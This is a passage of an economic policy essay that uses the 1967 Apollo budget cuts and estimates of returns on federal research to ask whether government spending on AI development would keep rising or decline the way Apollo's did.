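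Discussing the later cuts in an interview published in The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter*, Charles Schultze, President Johnson's budget director from 1965 to 1968, said Apollo's spending had already peaked by the time the Vietnam War became expensive, because contractors had built most of the large equipment. In fiscal 1966 the moon landing cost a little over $4 billion, while planning for what would follow it cost only $14 million. No program of comparable size was ready to replace Apollo as it wound down.

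Early in 1966 Schultze advised Johnson to delay the landing into the 1970s and cancel the projects planned to follow it. Johnson refused. He also put off asking for a tax increase to pay for the war, because he expected Congress to demand cuts in his new domestic programs in return. When he did ask in 1967, Congress demanded spending cuts, and the administration agreed to find about $2.5 billion. Schultze recalled proposing to take roughly $350 million of this from the space program. That was 14 percent of the savings, although the program was at most about 5 percent of the budget.

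*Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, reports that Congress cut $517 million from the $5.1 billion NASA requested for fiscal 1968. In August 1967 Johnson said he would not oppose the reduction, because the deficit might reach $29 billion instead of the $8.1 billion forecast that year. He said the country had to distinguish "between the necessary and the desirable." Congress cut Apollo by only 2 percent, but it cut Apollo Applications, the program meant to follow the Moon landings, by 31 percent and space science by 22 percent. It eliminated advanced mission studies and a planetary program called Voyager.

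The government was finding far larger sums for other purposes, which suggests that a lack of means was not what held research spending down. Schultze put the extra cost of the Vietnam War at $20 billion to $25 billion a year by about 1969. That was roughly 2 percent of GDP, the same share that all federal research had taken in 1964. Military space budgets rose by 28 percent between fiscal 1965 and 1969, while NASA's fell by 24 percent. The country still had engineers who could build rockets and satellites, and the government wanted more of them to work for the military.

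Practical limits had some effect. Schultze said that NASA's spending in the year after his 1967 proposal fell further than he had recommended, partly because the program was running late. But such delays only postpone spending, so they do not explain a decline that lasted for decades.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found the same connection between missions and funding over a much longer period. They read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress changed research funding at five major agencies between 1947 and 2019. Of 257 large changes, they linked only 46 to short-term economic conditions such as a recession or high inflation. Most of the others served a particular mission, such as building missile submarines or curing cancer. They found no case in which Congress increased research funding because an economic boom had brought in more tax revenue.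 *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*, their companion history, counts 218 large changes in its February 2026 version.

### Returns on federal research

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that returns on nondefense research were high enough to imply that the government spent much too little on it. If Congress had set research budgets by their economic return, the falling share of GDP would instead suggest that returns were falling.

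They use the same history of budget decisions but exclude the 46 changes that responded to the economy, since a recession could affect both research funding and later productivity. They track business productivity for 15 years after each remaining change, controlling for earlier productivity, stock prices, military spending news and other influences. Their measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labor and capital does not explain.

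Productivity changes little for several years after an increase in nondefense research funding, then rises slowly. An increase large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent leaves productivity about 0.2 percent higher after 15 years. Some of that gain probably comes from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments build in the same period. Excluding this contribution, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that the same increase in the research stock raises output by about 0.11 percent.

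The stock of government research averaged about 6.6 percent of GDP. Dividing the elasticity of 0.11 by 0.066 implies that an additional dollar of research capital raises output by about $1.70 a year. The paper's own estimates of the return range from 140 to 210 percent.

The results for defense research vary too much to support a conclusion. Secrecy may keep companies from using the findings, and more of the money goes to developing particular weapons. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. Gross and Sampat's study of the Second World War suggests that military research can have economic value. By 1970, US patenting in the technologies that the wartime research office had funded most heavily had grown over 50 percent more than patenting abroad. Gross and Sampat find that this growth did not depend on continued federal funding.

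The 140 to 210 percent range is unusually high. Romer cites an older survey by the economist Zvi Griliches, in which most estimates of the return on research fall between 20 and 60 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) reviews why such estimates vary so widely. Studies use different methods and data, and most count only outcomes that are easy to measure, such as patents, publications and financial gains. Few can establish what would have happened without the funding. The federation wants better evidence partly to help defend research budgets, but without that comparison, published returns could be too high as well as too low.

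Narrower studies avoid some of these difficulties, but Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a careful study of one program may not represent government research as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens cover nearly all government research, but they have to separate its effect from everything else that changed in the economy over 15 years.

Even a return of 20 percent would make it hard to argue that Congress cut research because it was no longer worthwhile. NASA also received most of the added money in the nondefense increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens study, so Congress was cutting an agency whose work contributed heavily to their high estimate. Officials in 1967 did not have that estimate, and Schultze thought human spaceflight produced little science for its cost. He later joked that it had been good value "as an entertainment tax." He and Johnson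 were deciding how much they wanted to go to the moon compared with fighting a war and expanding Medicare.

### Which limits apply to AI

A shortage of researchers would constrain an AI project much less than it constrained the laboratories Goolsbee studied. Salaries make up most ordinary research spending, and in the 1990s universities spent only 5 to 7 percent of their research money on equipment. The leading AI developers spend more than half their research budgets on computing. If salaries were a quarter of a project's costs, doubling them would raise the total by a quarter.

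Romer anticipated this argument. He writes that a government can buy more research with a fixed number of scientists if the supply of computers and laboratory equipment responds easily to demand. That condition holds only partly for AI, because demand from data centers has already raised the price of memory chips. A large federal purchase could raise chip prices further, as Cold War contracts raised physicists' wages, and companies would again pay more for their own research.

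But chip production can probably expand faster than a scientific workforce. Researchers' share of the labor force grew by between 5 and 6 percent a year from 1950 to the late 1960s. Davidson expects chip production to grow by 22 percent a year, which would double output in three and a half years. The supply of chips and power would limit how quickly a state could usefully increase its spending, but there is no particular reason it would stop that spending at 2 percent of GDP.

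A limit on demand would apply to AI only if the competition could end or lose its urgency. The moon race had a clear finish, and spending began to fall before anyone reached it because most of the equipment already existed. AI development has no obvious finish. A better model could reveal new military uses and dangers, and a rival's better model could prompt new spending, as Sputnik did. If that happened every year or two, the government would keep finding reasons to spend, and the decline of the 1960s would be a poor guide to spending on AI.

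This reply has two problems. Federal research never regained its 1964 share of GDP, although the Soviet Union remained a threat for decades, and much of the later response consisted of maintaining forces the United States had already developed. A lasting rivalry over AI could likewise lead a government to buy more chips for existing models, or more services from private companies, without expanding its research program.

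The cuts of 1967 also suggest which AI spending would be most vulnerable. Congress protected the goal Kennedy had announced and cut the projects planned to follow it. A cluster already under construction might be similarly safe, but its successor would need a new appropriation, perhaps in a year with a war or a large deficit. Because chips age quickly, a government would often have to decide whether to fund a new cluster. Each time, supporters would have to show that the last model was good enough to justify a larger one, and one disappointing result could weaken their case.

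How a government defines its aim may therefore matter more than the technology. If it promises to build AGI before China does, its spending could follow Apollo's, peaking shortly before success and then declining. If it promises to stay ahead of China indefinitely, the work has no end date, and the budget would depend on how long voters and Congress thought the lead was worth its cost.
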